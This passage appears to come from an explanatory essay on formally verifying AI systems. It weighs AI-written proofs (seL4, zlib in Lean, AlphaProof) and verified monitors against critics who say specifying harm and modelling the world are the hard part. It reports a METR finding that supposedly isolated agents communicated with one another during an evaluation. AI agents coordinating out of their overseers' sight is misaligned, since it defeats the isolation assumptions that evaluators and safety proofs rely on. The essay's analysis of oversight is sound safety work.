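The best argument for the programme is that AI is greatly reducing the work needed to produce proofs. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, and at that rate a million lines would take about 2,900. Few organisations could commit that much labour, even though the results can be excellent. In a US military research programme, expert attackers failed to break into verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter.

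AI models can now do much of this work. On a 2025 benchmark of over 12,000 specifications, their success rate at writing verified code ranged from 27% to 82%, depending on the proof language. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

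Ammann also points to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose Lean proofs reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Although such proofs are hard to find, a computer can check them mechanically with little computation, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

Proofs that take less work would let developers of a Simplex design verify much more capable monitors and fallbacks, as well as the operating systems they run on. Such proofs would help less with the language model itself, because AI can prove a property only if it is true, and most language models probably have some prompt that makes them write harmful text.

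### The hard part is the world model

Critics accept that proofs are getting easier to produce but argue that the main obstacle has always been specifying what to prove. The theorem about zlib has a short, clear statement, but a proof that an AI's actions won't harm anyone needs a definition of harm and an accurate model of everything those actions affect.

One proposed application is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that its products are safe. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, such a proof might need to model the virus's effects on the human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even a good model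 would need accurate data about the body's current state, which can be as hard to obtain as the model itself.

Critics also point to existing engineering. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof covered errors in the software's design, not the landing. No one has proved that self-driving cars will never crash, despite large investments in their safety.

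Supporters reply that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify instead of having to verify whatever already exists. For example, verifying a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences from an approved list doesn't require a model of the human body. This is a good answer where such restrictions are acceptable, as with the spending limit. But the restricted machine is useless for research on new sequences, and its safety depends on the people who approve the list.

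A proof's assumptions can fail even inside a computer, where the rules are supposed to be known. The nonprofit evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during an OpenAI evaluation. A proof that assumed isolation would not have applied to them.

The two sides partly agree. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine them carefully. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that check whether observations still fit the world model. Such a monitor could detect that the vehicle is braking at 4 m/s² instead of 5, though perhaps too late for the vehicle to stop in time.

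Someone who relies on a proof also needs to know that it describes the system they are using. A user of an online chatbot can check a proof in full and still not know which model is answering. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. Possible solutions include hardware that can attest to the software it is running, but the user then has to trust its manufacturer.
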